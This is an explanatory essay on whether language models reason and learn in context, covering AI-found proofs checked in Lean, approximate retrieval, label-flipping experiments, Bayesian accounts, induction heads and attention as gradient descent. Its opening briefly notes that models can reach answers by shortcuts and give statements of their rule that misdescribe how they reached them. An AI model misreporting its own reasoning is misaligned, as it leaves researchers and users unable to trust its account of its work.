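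If a model reaches right answers through a shortcut, its score overstates how well it generalises. But the evidence for the shortcut is the model's own statement of its rule, and such statements can misdescribe how a model reached its answer. A better test would be a new puzzle in which the shortcut and the intended rule lead to different answers. The results are for models from 2025, and Quanta Magazine mentions no repeat of the study with later models.

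### Proofs that nobody had written

In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine, the model solved it in a single attempt. When the magazine asked Bubeck whether a proof checker had helped, he answered that people don't use one when they reason. People supplied the question and decades of earlier work on it, and they helped edit the published summary of the chain of thought.

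The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, involved closer collaboration. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof he had found with Claude on November 20, 2026. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

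With Lean, no one has to trust the model or its explanation. Lean can also help during the search by rejecting a faulty step and showing where the fault is. If each of the 17 million lines had a 99.999% chance of being right at the first attempt, the chance that all were right would be about one in 10⁷⁴. Claude or Alpöge must therefore have corrected mistakes along the way, presumably with Lean's help. The models Apple tested had no such help when they listed their moves. This may partly explain why models can contribute to a very long proof and still fail at a children's puzzle.

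These results are part of a larger wave of AI results in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, during that wave. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The author also looked for signs that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a program can sometimes do by trying many candidates. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

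Memorisation of whole solutions can't explain such results, since no text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to memorise. It could explain some earlier results. Mitchell mentions a set of programming problems of which GPT-4 solved all ten published before its training data ended and none of the ten published later.

### People are misled by content too

Irrelevant features of a problem often mislead people, though the argument from failure assumes that they would not mislead a reasoner. Millière and Buckner noted that people accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusions are believable. In *Language Models, like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave language models the kinds of logic problems psychologists use with people. Models and people both did better when the content fitted everyday expectations,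 and worse when logic conflicted with those expectations.

Sensitivity to content therefore isn't enough to show that something doesn't reason. Mitchell accepts that people rely on familiar patterns, but points out that they can sometimes set the content aside, given time and a reason. The relevant comparison is then how performance changes when a person or a model gets more time, not whether either ever makes a mistake. Longer chains of thought helped models with Alice's family, but didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi beyond a certain number of disks.

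The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test for separating models from people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, considers Apple's results devastating, but concedes that many people also fail with eight disks. He attributes their failure to limited memory, which he says doesn't excuse a computer's failure. Iman Mirzadeh, one of Apple's researchers, told Marcus that their argument was that the models' written steps show a process that is "not logical and intelligent", not that people have no limits. This argument relies on the written steps rather than the scores, and those steps may not reflect the process that produced the moves.

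The riddles provide a better comparison because people and models answered the same questions and made different kinds of mistakes. People tended to miss tricks, while models tended to see tricks that weren't there. This suggests that they chose their answers differently, at least when the models had to answer immediately. It doesn't show that only people were reasoning, since a person who knows many riddles might make the same mistake as the models.

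### Why the answers alone can't prove reasoning

The argument from success also has a gap, because no number of correct answers logically guarantees that a system reasoned its way to them. Blockhead, a lookup machine imagined by Ned Block, would answer logic puzzles as well as the people who filled its database could, but only by looking up their answers. A system that doesn't reason can therefore behave in the same way as one that does.

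No real model can be such a machine, because the database would be too large. Suppose there were only ten sensible ways to continue a text after each token. A list of all sensible texts of 80 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, would have 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No model has nearly enough weights to store that list. A model that responds sensibly to far more texts than it could store has to compute its responses from something more compact.

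The new proofs are also too long to have been found by blind search. In principle, a program with no insight into mathematics could eventually prove anything that Lean can prove, by writing out every possible Lean text in order of length until Lean accepted one as a proof. But even a shorter version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posted on November 25, has 76,000 lines. If there were only two options for each line, the number of possible texts would have almost 23,000 digits, so something has to guide the search towards promising steps.

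This argument leaves many possibilities open, because the proofs show that a model's results can be logically valid but don't identify the process that produced them. Quanta Magazine recalls that in the 1990s, before a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov by brute-force search, it was hard to imagine how one could. A model's guidance could come from general rules, many heuristics or a mixture of the two, as in the experiments on arithmetic. By Buckner's lower bound, sufficiently flexible heuristics might count as reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would still require researchers to find built-in formal rules and the states on which they act.

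### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he places between lookup and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a chain of thought makes the model more likely to retrieve text with the right form. Mathematics and programming suit such a system because developers can check the results and use them as a training signal. The model learns what successful steps look like and combines similar ones.

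He argues that a model is unlikely to describe its reasoning step by step before answering, because this is much harder than guessing the solution. That is plausible when the answer is a number, but the argument doesn't apply to proofs, where the steps are the solution and there is nothing shorter to guess.

The retrieval hypothesis makes different predictions about new proofs depending on how approximate the retrieval can be. If a model needs a close match for the whole argument, it should succeed mainly on theorems whose proofs resemble published ones. The Riemann hypothesis is a difficult case for this version, since specialists who knew the literature had looked for a proof for more than 160 years. If the model can instead retrieve many small pieces, adapt each one to a new setting and combine them so that every step follows, the hypothesis allows for new proofs. But this version no longer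 contrasts clearly with reasoning, because mathematicians also build proofs from techniques they have learned. Retrieval would explain where the pieces came from, but not how the model adapted and combined them.

The hypothesis also suggests that a model should depend heavily on checking, because many of the texts it stitches together will look right but be wrong. The unit distance proof shows that a model can sometimes succeed without a proof checker, but one success doesn't show how often it fails on similar problems. Researchers could compare success rates with and without Lean on the same set of open problems. They could also take a theorem that a model has proved and train a similar model without the most closely related papers. If the proof depended on a close match, the second model should rarely find it. If the second model still found it, approximate retrieval would have to include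 the ability to construct an argument from distantly related parts.

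## What examples in a prompt change

In-context learning raises a dispute similar to the one over retrieval. The examples in a prompt might teach a model a new task, or they might only show it which familiar task to do. Brown and colleagues left this question open when they introduced the term. Other researchers have since investigated it by changing the labels (the answers given in the examples) and checking how the model's answers change.

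### Four versions of one prompt

Suppose that a prompt contains four short film reviews with labels, followed by a fifth review, "I laughed all the way through", for the model to label. A researcher could label the four examples in different ways:

| | True labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" | positive | positive | negative | foo |
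| "Two hours I'll never get back" | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| "The whole cast is wonderful" | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| "I walked out halfway" | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| Answer from a model that only recognises the task | positive | positive | positive | foo or bar, by chance |
| Answer from a model that learns from the pairs | positive | no pattern to follow | negative | foo |

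With true labels, both kinds of model answer "positive", so a correct answer doesn't show which kind it came from. The other versions can distinguish the two kinds.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the two processes task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the reviews and the set of labels but not how they are paired, so shuffling the labels would not change its prediction. In task learning, the model uses the pairs to learn a connection between inputs and labels that it did not get from training.

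### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared true and random labels on 26 datasets, covering tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions. It tested six models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, using two methods to get answers from each. The direct method compares how probable each label is after the text, and the channel method compares how probable the text is after each label. With 16 examples in the prompt, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

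When there are only two labels, about half of randomly chosen labels are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept at least 92% of the improvement from correctly labelled examples. In the fourth, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the texts with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Under the direct method, using random English words as labels gave scores 5 to 16 points lower than using random labels from the right set. Models given only the texts or only the labels scored about the same as models given no examples, or worse. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to set them out.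 Min and colleagues concluded that, on a strict definition of learning, the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) objects that these averages hide large differences between tasks. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points higher with all the labels correct than with all of them wrong. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels that were wrong, so making half of them wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 points. Labels mattered least on tasks that the models could hardly do even with correct labels, because accuracy had little room to fall. They also mattered less under the channel method.

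The same paper proposes a way to calculate how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct labels:

(accuracy with true labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with true labels − accuracy with no examples)

If a model scores 60% with no examples, 70% with randomly labeled examples and 80% with correctly labeled ones, correct labels account for 10 of the 20 points gained, or half. The other 10 points remain when the labels are random.

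### Flipped and invented labels

Random labels give a model nothing consistent to learn, so ignoring them may be sensible. Flipped labels are a better test because they follow a rule that conflicts with what the words normally mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in prompts with 16 examples of each class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would get 0%.

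When the examples in the prompt had flipped labels, small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with true labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it gave the flipped answer 77.5% of the time. The largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override the usual meaning of labels as they get larger.

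They found a similar pattern when they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights stayed near chance, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at using invented labels but worse at following flipped ones. With flipped labels, the original PaLM models' accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. A model's results with flipped labels therefore depend on its training as well as its size.

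Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure task recognition, and invented labels (numbers, letters or symbols) to measure task learning. They reassigned the invented labels for each prompt, because models connect even "0" with negative reviews. With random labels and only eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance on average over 16 datasets. Larger models and longer prompts hardly improved on this. With invented labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, but large models kept improving as the prompt got longer. With more than 16 examples, the largest models did better with invented labels than with random ones.

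These results help reconcile the earlier studies. Min and colleagues had mostly tested models with 13 billion weights or fewer, on prompts with 16 examples, and under those conditions models rely mainly on task recognition. According to Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, the two abilities also compete during training, and models in which they compete more strongly do worse at in-context learning.

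A model may need to learn little to succeed with invented labels. If it can already tell good reviews from bad ones, it only has to work out whether "foo" means good or bad. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do this by connecting the pattern to concepts from its training, which could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

### Comparison with a standard learner

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) used a stricter test, a task that no model could have seen in training. The models read private messages between two of the researchers and had to identify who wrote each one. A model might know in general how to compare writing styles, but it could learn these two people's styles only from the prompt. All but one of the models tested did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller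 ones. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that examples can teach a model something new.

Kossen and colleagues then compared models with an idealised learner that uses the labels, eventually learns any consistent rule, and gives every example equal weight. The models met the first standard. Meta's LLaMa-2-70B did worse on all nine datasets when the labels were random. The effect often didn't show up in accuracy, so the researchers also measured the probability the model gave the right label. On SST-2, a standard set of film reviews, random labels typically cut that probability by about 40%. A fall from 0.95 to 0.57, for example, would not change the model's answer or its accuracy.

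When the labels were flipped, the models, including some of the smaller ones, gave the flipped answer more often than chance. This contradicts Jerry Wei and colleagues' claim that small models don't change their predictions. But the models' predictions stayed less certain than with true labels, and this gap stopped shrinking well before the prompt reached its maximum length. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but did not close the gap. Invented labels, which had no earlier meaning to overcome, were easier to learn than flipped ones.

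The models also gave more weight to later examples. Kossen and colleagues gave them equal numbers of true and flipped examples in different orders, and the models leaned towards the kind of answer that came last. An idealised learner would ignore the order. But a person who noticed that the labels had switched halfway through might also follow the most recent ones, so this preference isn't necessarily a failure to learn.

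### Newer models and longer prompts

More recent studies disagree about how well small models follow flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled 90.4% of SST-2 reviews correctly with no examples, 92.5% with eight true examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples can't change what labels mean to models of this size, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

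The flipped examples greatly reduced accuracy but did not completely reverse the answers. Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which conflicted with the flipped examples. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the effect might well have kept growing with longer prompts.

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also reports that examples alone work badly with flipped labels, and that fine-tuning works much better. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), however, reports that every model in its experiments, including one with only 1.3 billion weights, learned flipped labels from examples in tasks that involved understanding a text.

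Longer prompts seem to help. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a model that learned flipped labels for financial news, but needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona. In 2024 Agarwal and co-workers tried prompts with hundreds of examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, cites their work as evidence that this many examples can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as evidence that smaller models still struggle with flipped labels. Both can be true if the benefit of a longer prompt depends on the model's size, as Pan and colleagues found for invented labels.

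*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) finds that examples in a prompt can help models that process both images and text overcome expectations learned in training. The experiments used up to 32 examples and models with up to 235 billion weights. Much of this newer work uses openly available models, many of them small, so it is weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

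### Inferring a hidden task

Some researchers think that a model handles examples by running something like gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts weights in training. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, instead propose that the model infers a hidden "concept" behind the text. A biography, for instance, often gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to identify the kind of document. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, the model can infer that the next name also needs a nationality.

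In mathematical terms, the model considers every possible concept and weights each one's prediction by how probable the concept is, given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

(The original formula has an integral in place of the sum, to allow for a continuous range of concepts.)

Suppose there are only two tasks for the film reviews, labelling them normally and labelling them the wrong way round. Before any examples, the model gives the normal task a probability of 99% and the flipped task 1%. In each task, 90% of labels follow the rule and 10% are mistakes. A flipped example is nine times as probable under the flipped task as under the normal one, so by Bayes' theorem each flipped example multiplies the odds of the flipped task by nine. The odds go from 1:99 to 9:99 after one example and 81:99 after two. The last column of the table shows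 how likely the model is to label "I laughed all the way through" negative.

| Flipped examples | Probability of the flipped task | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% |

After two flipped examples, for instance, the probability of "negative" is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.46.

The account can also explain why random labels do little harm. Two true examples and two flipped ones cancel out, which leaves the odds at 1:99, so the model still labels reviews normally. Random labels can even help if the model also gives some probability to other tasks, such as naming a film's genre, because the words "positive" and "negative" make those tasks unlikely.

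To test their idea, Xie and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial text generated from five concepts. The models predicted the right token more often when the prompt contained more examples, but they failed when the examples came from concepts absent from the training text. This is like giving the flipped task in the calculation above a starting probability of zero, which no number of examples can raise. On this version of the account, in-context learning means recognizing a task from the training text.

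Some of the later results don't fit the two-task calculation. Multiplying odds gives the same result in any order, but Kossen and colleagues found that the order of the examples matters. By the calculation, a model given enough examples should become as certain about flipped labels as about true ones, but the models tested stayed less certain. A more complicated Bayesian model could allow for the task to change partway through a prompt, and would then give recent examples more weight.

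Liu argues against the Bayesian account with another experiment on labels. Six models with up to 8 billion weights had to label descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models chose "dog" for at most 12% of the descriptions of dogs. Liu grants that a Bayesian learner might also conclude from such a prompt that the answer is always "cat". So Liu also tried a mixture of nonsense labels, such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", which should give such a learner no information. Four models gave these words 42% to 67% of the total probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. But the nonsense labels do give a Bayesian learner information, because they strongly suggest that the next answer will be another nonsense word, even though they don't indicate which animal a description fits.

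### Testing for Bayesian inference

A Bayesian learner doesn't have to be limited to tasks from its training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares small transformers trained on several kinds of task with two Bayesian predictors. In one task, which was to predict the next ball drawn from an urn, the memorising predictor covers only the urns that appeared in training, while the generalising predictor covers every possible mixture of balls.

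Suppose the training data had only two urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 90%, and 7 of the first 10 balls from a new urn are red. The memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to this being the 90% urn, and gives the next ball an 89% chance of being red. The generalising predictor, if it starts by treating all proportions as equally likely, gives it a chance of (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 67%. Both follow Bayes' rule, but only the generalising predictor can learn a proportion that was not in the training data.

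The transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalising one when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalised at first, then shifted to memorising as training continued. The Bayesian account is therefore compatible with both task recognition and task learning, and which of these a model does can depend on how varied its training data is.

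Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the Bayesian account on large language models. They used a requirement called the martingale property, under which a learner can't gain information by imagining more data. The generalising predictor satisfies it. If it imagines an eleventh ball, that ball has an 8/12 chance of being red. A red ball would raise the chance of red for the twelfth to 9/13, and a ball of another colour would lower it to 8/13. The average is (8/12) × (9/13) + (4/12) × (8/13) = 8/12, the same as before.

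The property matters in practice. A drug company might have results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and use a model to predict the rest. If the predictions shifted on average as the model filled in more results, they would depend on which patient's result it filled in first.

Falck and colleagues gave models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the results of 50 coin flips, some of them from biased coins, and had them generate more. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 often did not. When they generated 100, more models left that range. Most models also failed a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed one with written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty shrank too slowly as the number of observed flips grew. Falck and colleagues concluded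 that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The failures over long runs are the weakest part of this evidence, because small errors add up over many flips, as they do over many moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem and relied mainly on short runs.

Their test also assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. This is true of coin flips, but order matters in ordinary text, so a Bayesian learner trained on such text could fail the test. The results count against the claim that these models treat examples as interchangeable evidence about one fixed task. They don't exclude every Bayesian account, but anyone who defends one has to specify what the model predicts will change from one example to the next.

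## Whether the model runs a learning algorithm on the prompt

The Bayesian accounts describe what a model predicts from the examples in its prompt, but not how it calculates the prediction. Other researchers have looked for the calculation, and their boldest proposal is that a forward pass runs a learning algorithm, with the examples as training data and the activations storing its results so far. If they are right, "learning" could be accurate even though the weights never change.

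### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism is a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues explain how the pair works in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Suppose the context is "zib mok tal zib", four made-up tokens. A head in an early layer copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's list of numbers, so the list for "mok" records that "zib" came before it. When processing the last token, "zib", a head in a later layer finds the token that had "zib" before it, "mok", and makes "mok" more probable as the next token.

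The second head is called an induction head, by analogy with inductive reasoning: "mok" followed "zib" once, so it may do so again. The mechanism needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "mok" and the second "zib" share no information until the first head has done its copying. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so it is content-general in Shea's sense. Olsson's group identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can't have memorised.

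Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, which is broader than doing a task from examples. They measured it by comparing a model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that, in models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early on, just as this measure improved sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the timing of the improvement also changed. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they described their case as circumstantial.

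Later experiments support a large role for these heads in some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three language models on predicting artificial sequences. When all the induction heads were disabled, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. The model with 3 billion weights also did much worse than before, but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

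Labelling film reviews takes more than literal copying, because the new review doesn't appear earlier in the prompt. A head would have to match loosely, by finding a similar review and copying its label. Olsson's group thought induction heads could do this, and saw some of them match more abstract patterns. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a separate set of heads that copy whole words by meaning, which models use to translate single words. When the team disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The team suggests that the heads that copy meaning may matter more for in-context learning in general.

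Even loose copying can't produce every answer. Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, then ends with 3. An exact induction head has no earlier 3 to match. A looser one might match 3 to 2, the nearest input, and copy its answer, 4. To answer 6, a model needs a rule that also covers inputs missing from the prompt.

### Gradient descent as attention

Finding such a rule from examples is called regression. The simplest kind of rule multiplies the input x by a number w, and gradient descent can find w. It starts from a guess, works out how the error would change if w changed slightly, and moves w in the direction that lowers the error. Here the error is half the sum of the squared differences between predictions and answers:

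L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The slope of this error is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ. If w starts at zero, the slope is −Σ yᵢ·xᵢ, and one step of size η against the slope gives

w = η Σ yᵢ·xᵢ

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sum is 2×1 + 4×2 = 10. A step of size 0.2 sets w to 2, and the prediction for a query of 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

The same prediction can be written without w:

prediction = Σ η·yᵢ·(xᵢ·query)

| Example | Input × query | Multiplied by the answer | Multiplied by the step size |
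|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1.2 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4.8 |
| Total | | 30 | 6 |

An attention head works similarly. It compares the current token with each earlier token by multiplying their numbers, which gives each earlier token a weight, then adds up information from those tokens according to their weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proved that a single simplified attention layer, with suitable parameters, produces exactly the result of one gradient step. The proof also covers inputs and answers that are lists of numbers.

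The step size of 0.2 was convenient because it reaches the right w in one step. With a step size of 0.1, w would be 1 and the prediction 3, but a second layer can take another step. In the construction, the first layer subtracts from each example's answer the part that w = 1 already accounts for, so the answers 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The second layer treats these remainders as the new answers and adds 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) = 0.5 to w, which raises the prediction to 4.5. Each further layer brings it closer to 6. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the activations carry the remaining errors from layer to layer.

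In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) similarly suggested that a transformer's activations encode a smaller model and update it as examples come in. They proved that a few layers of a more standard transformer can take a gradient step. They also showed that a transformer can compute the best-fitting rule more directly, by correcting an exact solution after each example.

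### Small transformers trained on regression

These proofs show that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald's group trained a single layer of the simplified attention on regression problems, with a new rule for each problem and ten examples to learn it from. The trained layer made nearly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. Its weights also matched the constructed ones after a simple rescaling, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights did equally well. This is good evidence about the mechanism, because two different procedures could make similar predictions, but a layer with the average of their weights would probably do worse.

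With more layers, the trained models did better than ordinary gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The researchers expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

Other experiments used standard transformers. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) tested one trained on rules with 20 inputs. It came close to ordinary least squares, the textbook method that finds the rule with the smallest squared error. Least squares makes no error once it has 20 examples without noise, while the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The transformer was tested on new rules, so it can't have memorised them. Akyürek and colleagues found a similar match with least squares, and could also recover an estimate of the rule from the activations in the later layers. They called that evidence preliminary,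 and it doesn't show that the model used the estimate.

Different models may reach the same answer by different methods. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes small transformers that mainly used the rescaling in layer normalisation to compute the least-squares answer without gradient descent. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same shift between generalising and memorising in regression as in the task with urns. They explain it as a trade-off in which the method that works for new rules is simpler, so a model can learn it first, but memorising the training rules eventually gives lower error on the training problems.

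### What the derivation assumes

The exact match with gradient descent depends on several simplifications:

- The attention is linear, which means that it uses the raw comparisons as weights. Ordinary attention first applies a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. With the comparisons 3 and 6 from the example, it would return an average of the answers 2 and 4, about 3.9, and later layers would have to do the rest.
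- Each token contains both an input and its answer. In ordinary text these are separate tokens, so an earlier layer has to join them. Von Oswald's group found that a two-layer model learned to do this by copying from neighbouring tokens, which resembles the first half of the induction mechanism.
- Researchers either choose the weights by hand or train the model on nothing but regression problems.
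- The problems themselves are simple. Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, note that earlier results relied on independent examples, and on rules and noise drawn from a bell curve.

When von Oswald's group used softmax and layer normalisation, the trained models still resembled gradient descent, though less closely.

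### Do language models do this?

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that people have treated a result about what transformers can do as a result about what language models actually do. A transformer trained only on regression problems has practised the task it is tested on, whereas a language model has trained on ordinary text, of which lists of inputs and answers are only a small part.

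They also compare the constructed weights with real ones. In a model the size of Meta's LLaMa-7B, more than 99.99% of the numbers in some of the constructed matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer values near zero. This mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks, because von Oswald's group had pointed out that only the products of certain matrices need to match, and multiplying matrices with few zeros can produce a matrix with many zeros.

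Their argument about order is better. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so the order of the examples makes no difference. But order does affect language models, as Kossen and colleagues also found. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) notes that the argument applies only to gradient descent on all the examples at once, since versions that process them one at a time can depend on order. Shen and colleagues tested such versions too. They put eight labeled news articles into ten different orders, and LLaMa-7B's output probabilities varied considerably more when the articles were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them.

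A further test compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on them. On SST-2, the set of film reviews, fine-tuning on 8 examples gave 49% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 75%. Putting a few examples in the prompt usually worked better than fine-tuning on the same ones. The ten most likely tokens also overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order.

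This is strong evidence against the 2023 claim by Dai and co-workers that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the language model itself. It is weaker evidence against the proposal that the activations contain a small model. Fine-tuning changes the weights of the large model, and Shen's group could test only a few guesses about which weights might correspond to the small one. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. They tested early models, and a stronger model could use a different method. Nobody in this debate has traced a gradient step through the layers of a language model the way Olsson's group traced copying through two attention heads.

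### Inputs unlike those in training

A transformer that runs a general algorithm should work on inputs unlike those it trained on. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested this with rules that had 20 inputs. During training, the inputs varied in only half of the 20 dimensions. A simpler version would have two inputs, with the second always zero in training. If a prompt then contained examples in which only the second input changed, least squares could estimate its effect as easily as it could the first input's.

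The transformer did well on new problems from the half it had trained on and badly on problems from the other half. Even on familiar inputs, once there were more than enough examples to determine the rule, its error was several orders of magnitude larger than that of least squares.

If the second input was always zero, nothing in training would have set the weights that process it, and the transformer might have learned to run gradient descent on the first input only. That would explain the failure on the other half. Hill and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing the transformer with least squares restricted to the familiar half, and the errors didn't match. The untrained weights may have added errors, so the mismatch doesn't entirely rule the idea out. But it does mean that "the transformer runs least squares" is wrong as a general description of the trained model.

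More varied training can help a model generalize. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer that had to continue curves. It failed on curves that mixed in other shapes when it had trained on only one wave shape. After training on three shapes, one at a time, it could also handle mixtures of the three, which it had never seen.

Transformers' limited precision is also evidence against the idea that they run gradient descent. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained transformers with up to 64 layers. If each layer took a gradient step, doubling the number of layers should have made the answers much more precise, but going from 32 to 64 made hardly any difference. The error stayed about a million times larger than gradient descent can reach.

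They also made the answers in the examples about ten times larger than in training. In the worked example, this would give the pairs (1, 20) and (2, 40), and the same gradient step would correctly predict 60. The transformer's error grew by a factor of 100 million. Liu and colleagues trace the problem partly to softmax, and prove that a single softmax attention head can't multiply two numbers exactly for every possible input. They got models to carry out precise gradient steps by using linear attention and a special training method. This helps explain why the simplified layers of von Oswald's group kept matching gradient descent when the inputs changed scale, while the standard transformers did not.

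These results count against the claim that standard transformers learn textbook algorithms, but they don't show that the models fail to learn from examples. The tests are about which procedure the model uses and how far it generalizes. A person who draws a line through points by eye is much less precise than least squares, and may do badly with unfamiliar scales, but still learns something about the points.

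### Context as a temporary change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach that needs neither linear attention nor regression. In each layer, the attention step produces a list of numbers, and the feed-forward step begins by multiplying this list by a matrix of weights, W. The context affects the result by changing the list, and the paper proves that a change in W could have had the same effect without the context.

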